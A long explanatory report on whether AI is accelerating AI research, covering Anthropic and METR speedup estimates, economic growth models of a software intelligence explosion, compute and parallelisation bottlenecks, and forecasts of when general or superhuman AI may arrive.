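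If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted material.

Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and growth in training compute hasn't sped up. If software used to provide two thirds of the progress, it now has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, since (2/3) × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If it used to provide half, it has to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share are uncertain.

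Software improvements require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in software, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires a labour speedup of about 4 to 9. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need even more help to keep up that pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10, though she thinks it could be much higher or lower.

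She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, because METR discounts those polls and the trials showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work.

Kwa's estimate fits a smaller speedup. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, Cotra's square rule makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. With software providing two thirds of total progress, total progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is within METR's range and equal to its result for all developers, though the exact match is a coincidence.

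Kwa's figure describes coding agents in the second quarter, and Anthropic has trained better models since. The researcher speedup could have grown from 2.5 to 10 by October, but that would be a fourfold increase in about five months. A somewhat smaller rise in productivity, combined with late gains from reasoning training, would explain the same benchmark scores with less extreme assumptions. Cotra's rule also depends on how much compute limits research. If labour matters more than experiments, a given speedup requires less help from AI.

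### Anthropic's reports before and after the assessment

Anthropic's statements changed quickly during 2026. Its February Risk Report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and said the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its overall pace.

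The August Risk Report said that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvements. Claude already wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems.

In the private version of that report, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a statement quoted in KSL's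 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

The exact value matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold if overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models available by 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

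In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's statistical range is too wide to establish this, since it runs from 1.5 to 2.8 even before accounting for other analysis choices. But the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, a much weaker condition than METR's estimate of 80%.

The policy compares the current rate of progress with a past rate, while other estimates compare it with the rate expected today without AI. If new ideas have become harder to find, progress without AI would be slower now than it used to be, so AI could be doubling the current pace even though progress is less than twice as fast as in the past. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to the threshold.

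OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of the tasks that their agents complete. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail, which makes it hard to check whether its agents have improved at everyday research as much as its benchmark scores suggest. The rising success rates in OpenAI's data don't show how much faster the company's research has become, because researchers may still wait for experiments, repair the agents' mistakes or spend the time they save on work of little value. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gained less than its competitors because its models were worse at coding and research, unless many of its staff were using Anthropic's models.

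## Growth models: whether efficiency gains can sustain their own acceleration

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. If each improvement does more to make later ones harder to find than to help find them, progress speeds up for a while and then slows. In a software intelligence explosion, automated research would instead improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In the growth models that economists now apply to AI, fully automating research isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause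 one.

### The feedback equation

The standard model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient.

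Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research, which must exceed 1 for an explosion.

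Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition through the combined strength of two feedback loops. Existing knowledge affects how easily researchers find new improvements, with a strength of 1 − β in this notation. Better software also supplies more AI researchers, which adds λ. The sum, 1 − β + λ, exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If software has improved at a steady rate, then R^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so the growth in effort has just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This requires

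λ × (log growth of R) = β × (log growth of A)

and therefore

r = (log growth of A) / (log growth of R)

Suppose research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, a log growth of 0.92. The table shows how r depends on the share of the yearly gain in software efficiency that comes from that research.

| Yearly gain due to research | Log growth of A | r | Result after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1.5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | Progress slows down |
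| ×3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | Progress accelerates |
| ×10 | 2.30 | 2.5 | Progress accelerates strongly |

All three rates are compatible with the evidence on software progress. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about threefold, and Ho's later best guess was tenfold. The rate due to research could be as low as 1.5-fold if most of the measured gain came from larger training runs. The conclusion about an explosion therefore depends on a rate for which researchers' estimates differ by far more than the distance to the threshold.

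Even an r below 1 allows a large temporary speedup. Suppose r is 0.8, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.625, and full automation multiplies research effort by 100. Progress immediately becomes 10 times as fast (100^0.5). It then slows, but the pace doesn't halve until software is 256 times as efficient. If software had been improving threefold a year before automation, that 256-fold gain would take about nine months, instead of five years at the earlier rate. The calculation leaves out every bottleneck except the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so it gives an upper limit on the speedup.

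### Published estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They combined estimates of software progress in each field with the number of published papers, which they used as a measure of research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty extends below 1.

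Papers are a poor measure of effort because ideas spread between fields. The transformer, for example, uses connections between layers that were inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind it. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's spending and staff after November 2022:

r = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the log growth rates of software efficiency, compute and staff, and ε is the weight of compute in research. The estimate uses 1.1 for software, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, or yearly growth of 3-fold, 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold. It sets ε at 0.67, based on the share of OpenAI's research budget spent on compute. These inputs give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The estimate leaves out research done outside OpenAI. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly than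 OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have argued that estimates based on threefold software progress are too low. Ho now agrees, and wrote for Epoch AI that his tenfold figure should raise r several-fold. In the steady-growth formula, r depends on the logarithm of the rate, so it rises about 2.1-fold. This would bring the OpenAI estimate to 2.0. But Ho is also unsure whether software improved that quickly before the recent growth in post-training. If progress has sped up, the formula's assumption of steady growth fails, and a recent rate can't be combined with older growth in effort.

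### The case for an explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make progress much faster. It also argues that progress would then keep accelerating only if the feedback from better AI outweighs diminishing returns.

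Chan and co-authors, including Eth, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, develop this argument. They estimate that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

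They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This timing depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. According to Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which means λ is about 1.4. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic, although they hope that estimates of the ratio are more reliable. In the feedback equation, the time until progress is ten times as fast is

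0.9 / ((λ − β) × initial log growth rate)

If r is 1.5 and software initially improves threefold a year, this is 1.8 years with λ at 1.4 and 4.9 years with λ at 0.5. The estimates of r are therefore better evidence that an explosion is possible than of how fast it would be.

The equation also implies that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date whenever r exceeds 1. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why real growth would struggle to follow the equation even for a while. Each cycle of the feedback loop takes time because an improved model has to be trained before it can contribute to research. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, however large the improvement in each. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time per generation rapidly shrinks towards zero.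 Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model through post-training, though nobody knows how far this can go.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a simulation in which AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency while compute for experiments stays constant. How much the fixed supply of compute limits progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

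Economists describe limited replacement with a production function:

F = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is effective research effort, L is labour and K is compute for experiments, with L and K each set to 1 at today's levels. The weight a is labour's present importance. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

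When ρ is negative, the labour term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, and F approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ). Research effort therefore has a ceiling, however many AI researchers a company runs. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives the example of ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Equal weights for labour and compute give roughly this result, since 0.5^(−5) is 32. A greater weight on compute lowers the ceiling considerably.

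| σ | ρ | Ceiling if compute has half the weight | Ceiling if compute has two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | ×32 | ×7.6 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | ×4 | ×2.3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | ×2 | ×1.5 |
| 0 | −∞ | ×1 | ×1 |

Ho and Whitfill examine the case of σ = 1, in which F = L^(1 − ε) × K^ε. There is no ceiling, but only labour grows after automation, so the threshold applies to (1 − ε) × r instead of r. They estimate ε from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff and including equity pay and a broader set of research costs raises that share to about 75%. They use a value of about two thirds, which divides every estimate of r by three. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and even the 2.5 for tenfold progress in the earlier illustration falls to 0.84.

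*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, for leading AI companies. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. In an alternative model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the estimate of σ is about zero, which means that more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

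The two results differ so much because they are based on different definitions of the input. If a company acquires ten times as much research compute while its experiments also become ten times as large, it has ten times the FLOP but can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages, but the choice of definition matters more than the precision of either estimate.

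One reply is that researchers may not need such large experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that automated researchers might improve these methods. But Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Another reply is that efficiency gains also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a company needs half as much compute to train a model to a given level of ability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow with A, and the original threshold of r = 1 applies even if neither input can replace the other. But this works only if an experiment's usefulness depends on the ability of the model it produces. If researchers have to test a method at the full number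 of FLOP they plan to use, better software doesn't let them run more tests.

### Training compute

Ho raises a separate problem with estimates of r. If most efficiency gains depend on scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, part of the measured software progress came from larger training runs rather than new discoveries. Existing models attribute all of that progress to research effort or to compute for experiments, so they would overstate what research could achieve with training compute held constant.

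Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms show how large the correction could be, using figures from Gundlach's study. Training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the historical path of growing compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time was about 7 months in the first case and 13 months in the second. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, r would be 1.4 and 0.7 respectively, on opposite sides of the threshold. Even the smaller gain came mostly from the transformer.

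These values are only illustrations, because they extrapolate from small experiments and leave out most progress in data and post-training. Data could matter a great deal. Ho suggests that automated researchers might cause an explosion just by building better tasks for reinforcement learning, which may not require larger training runs. But Forethought's notes suggest that this kind of training may work much better on large models, so training compute could limit this route too.

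The same evidence can also support the case for an explosion. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, the past is a poor guide to how many improvements remain at today's scale or a future one. If an explosion began when companies could train with 10³² FLOP, researchers might find many methods that don't work at 10²⁷. Large gains are also easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers would need less skill to discover that transformers are better.

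Ho accepts that automated researchers might find methods that work much better at the same training compute, but he thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since people haven't found them yet. He expects strong compute bottlenecks and leans against an explosion. He still gives roughly a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

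### Dividing research among many agents

The standard equation doesn't limit how quickly research can proceed, so with enough researchers it would allow software to improve a thousandfold in five minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares this to a robot factory with an unlimited number of engineers, who still couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes because they would have to design, build and test changes in sequence.

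Two research teams that discover the same algorithm contribute no more than one, unlike two factories, which can produce twice as many robots by doing the same work. Additional researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". Examples are simulators that let engineers test several changes at once and software that coordinates teams of agents. Effective research effort is then limited by the number of researchers or the number that this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

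If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the software itself, Trammell finds that an explosion still occurs, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot keep it rising indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but not sufficient. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

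AI agents have some advantages over people in dividing work. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time gain. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

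Naam thinks the returns to additional agents are already very weak. In the tests he reviews, each tenfold increase in agents raises scores on hard problems by no more than the previous one did. If research worked this way, λ would fall towards zero as the workforce grew, and the feedback would stop. A team of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam replies that the team's size doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed.

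Naam's evidence fits the growth equation only partly, because the tests measure whether a larger team can solve harder problems, while λ measures how much faster a larger team makes progress. He agrees that more agents can solve many problems faster. A small λ doesn't by itself imply a small r, because r is the ratio of λ to β, and historical estimates of r already reflect past returns to larger teams. Naam's objection is strongest if returns fall at team sizes that human researchers never reached, which is also Trammell's concern.

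More capable AI can also speed up research in ways that more copies of the same AI can't. Ho and Whitfill point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the two effects by dividing research into many tasks, all of which are needed and some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour for the automated tasks. But if people must do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can become at most ten times as fast, however many copies a company runs. Greater capability raises this limit by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it tests only whether AI can replace human labour.

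### Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam applied some of these arguments to company data. Using a calibration he calls tentative, he calculated that the feedback from AI to its own improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to automate its own development eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

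Naam relied heavily on data from inside OpenAI. Of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models completed only 86% without help. Its researchers used 124 times as many AI tokens each as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Taken at face value, this means the number of experiments grows as the number of tokens to the power of 0.1, so doubling the experiments takes about 1,000 times as many tokens.

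The token figures can't establish such weak returns. Suppose a researcher working alone produces 1 unit of output, and AI initially adds 0.005. If AI's contribution grows in proportion to its tokens, 124 times as many tokens raise it to 0.62. Total output then rises from 1.005 to 1.62, or 1.6-fold, although the returns to AI labour haven't diminished at all. The small increase could reflect how little AI contributed at the start. The number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and it doesn't measure whether AI helped researchers choose better experiments.

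Later data support some of Naam's other inputs more than others. By October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability had apparently barely increased, but their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had more than doubled. Naam also noted that Anthropic had recorded no research tasks that AI completed fully autonomously. But Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

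Naam's claim that progress showed no signs of acceleration has held up less well. In November, METR assessed that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, probably mostly because of AI. Sceptics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* respond that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but more compute for experiments could still have helped. A doubling also doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing.

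Cunningham and colleagues find a smaller shortfall than Naam. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the ECI raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The effect of each point would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as large, compared with Naam's 5 to 10 times. For models that gain 15 points a year, research productivity would rise 3.6-fold a year at 9% a point and 8.1-fold at 15%.

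Their 9% figure relies on reports of productivity, which have often been too optimistic. Anthropic's staff polls have the same weakness and give a similar result. The reported productivity gain doubled over a few months. If the polls were three or four months apart and the company's own index was rising by about 29 points a year, productivity grew 7% to 10% per index point. If the workers surveyed overestimated their gains, the loop is weaker and Naam's figure may be closer to the truth.

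Both calculations put the present feedback below the threshold, but it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect of each additional point has been increasing. The feedback could also strengthen and then weaken as researchers run into a bottleneck, which would produce only a temporary acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration very loose and say its most uncertain part is the effect of better models on algorithmic research. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

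Other economists are more doubtful. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress requires more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the feedback equation already assumes that ideas get harder to find. An explosion depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Dwarkesh Patel thinks it may, because AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

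### Experiments that would measure the feedback

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on existing data can add little, and propose controlled experiments instead. To measure how much research is limited by compute, a company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, experiment compute would be a weak bottleneck. Researchers could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

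They also want experiments that separate better data from better algorithms. If most progress came from data, they would consider an explosion less likely, though AI can also filter data, generate new problems and build training tasks. Patel and Han ran such an experiment, comparing old and new training recipes and datasets, but used tiny models.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small GPT model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The results would show at what team size additional agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The fixed period matters because a longer project would also use up the easiest ideas, which would mix the effect of duplication (λ) with that of ideas becoming harder to find (β).

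Companies could provide other useful numbers without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider staff numbers, compute use and compute's share of research spending relatively easy for companies to track. They suggest companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

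The most informative scaling experiments would be much harder to arrange. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

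## Forecasts: when general and superintelligent systems are expected

Forecasts made in 2026 for AI that outperforms skilled professionals range from 2027 to about 2050. Some forecasters calculate a date from trends in compute and software, and others rely on judgement. The calculation requires estimates of how fast effective compute is growing and how much of it a system needs to reach the milestone. Researchers can roughly measure the growth, but nobody can measure the requirement until such a system exists, so every model uses a proxy for it.

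### Cotra's model of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model for forecasting "transformative AI" in 2020, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system using 2020 methods, and lowered the figure for each later year to allow for better algorithms. She then estimated when a developer could afford a training run of that size, given cheaper chips and larger budgets.

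Cotra used biological proxies to estimate the compute required. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so the first 30 years of life, about 10⁹ seconds, amount to 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating animal evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as large as a brain. Her median date was about 2050.

The compute requirement affects this result most, because the proxies for it span 17 powers of ten. Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the requirement about as often, and that spending on the largest run would eventually double every two years. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so each extra power of ten in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years. Actual growth has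 been much faster. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, which combined with the 2024 estimate of 2.8-fold annual software progress means that effective compute grows 14-fold a year, or tenfold in under eleven months.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She adopted a lower bar, AI that can automate AI research, because she expected the rest to follow quickly. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, which would reduce the compute needed. According to AI Prophecy Index, a site that tracks predictions, she has publicly moved her forecast earlier twice, as AI advanced faster than she had expected. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though she also called for far more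 and better evidence.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecasting model is separate from the scenario and uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
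- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

The model requires an estimate of the effective compute at which an Automated Coder becomes possible. At first the group inferred this from METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two serious weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow ever faster as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

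In August the group therefore turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The method is to find how often (uplift − 1) doubles and extrapolate to the level expected of an Automated Coder. If uplift is 3 today and an Automated Coder needs 33, then (uplift − 1) has to rise from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings, or two years at one doubling every six months. If engineers exaggerate and the true uplift is only 2, one more doubling is needed and the forecast moves six months later. If the doubling time is nine months, the forecast moves a year later. The growth rate can therefore matter more than the present level, which is useful because engineers' own estimates of uplift are often too high.

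AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. That median changed little in August. The large revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

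This change depends on how much of Anthropic's speedup comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate the AI-driven part at 1.7-fold, which is about consistent with METR's figures if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher using several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
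| Linear growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company. The extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and reported speedups also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late.

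The February date is especially fragile. In August, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure therefore selects unusual ones, in which AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later. They looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

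The 1.7 figure could also be wrong. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24-fold, and outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues' case for 2027 is therefore a strong reason to take that date seriously, but not to expect it. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the shift toward earlier dates but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

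### Forecasts from panels, laboratory leaders and surveys

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a poll of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. One question was when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Superforecasters gave it an 80% chance of happening this century, and experts gave a similar figure. This suggests that the typical superforecaster sees only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2047, so the median dates would be later without that assumption.

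Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it could derive general relativity. Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported in November 2026. He uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than deriving general relativity.

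Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff but 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The surveys covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, and a second public poll in September gave 44%. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. This is a weaker milestone than the Superhuman AI Researcher, with a later date, although staff answered before METR's assessment.

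About a quarter of Anthropic employees, and a similar share of the public, think today's systems can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten employees expect AI to carry out research autonomously by 2027, compared with 38% of the public, so familiarity with current AI doesn't explain most of the gap. Employees may extrapolate better because they see unreleased models. They also work for a company whose value depends on such expectations, so their near-unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

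### How much the definitions explain

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
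| Anthropic's staff | Able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
| Experts | The same | 2050, if this century |

Forecasts from a single panel can differ by decades depending on the milestone. The same experts who gave 2050 as the date for AI to be able to do every non-physical occupation expected it to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The broader milestone is strict because a single occupation that AI can't yet do can delay it.

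Different definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, while the panel's AI has to beat only the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a substantial chance about two decades earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared well-known forecasters using a shared definition, which was AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledged that this definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely.

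Experts also disagree when they all answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. A common definition of AGI would make forecasts easier to compare, but much of the spread would remain.

### Capability dates and the pace of change in society

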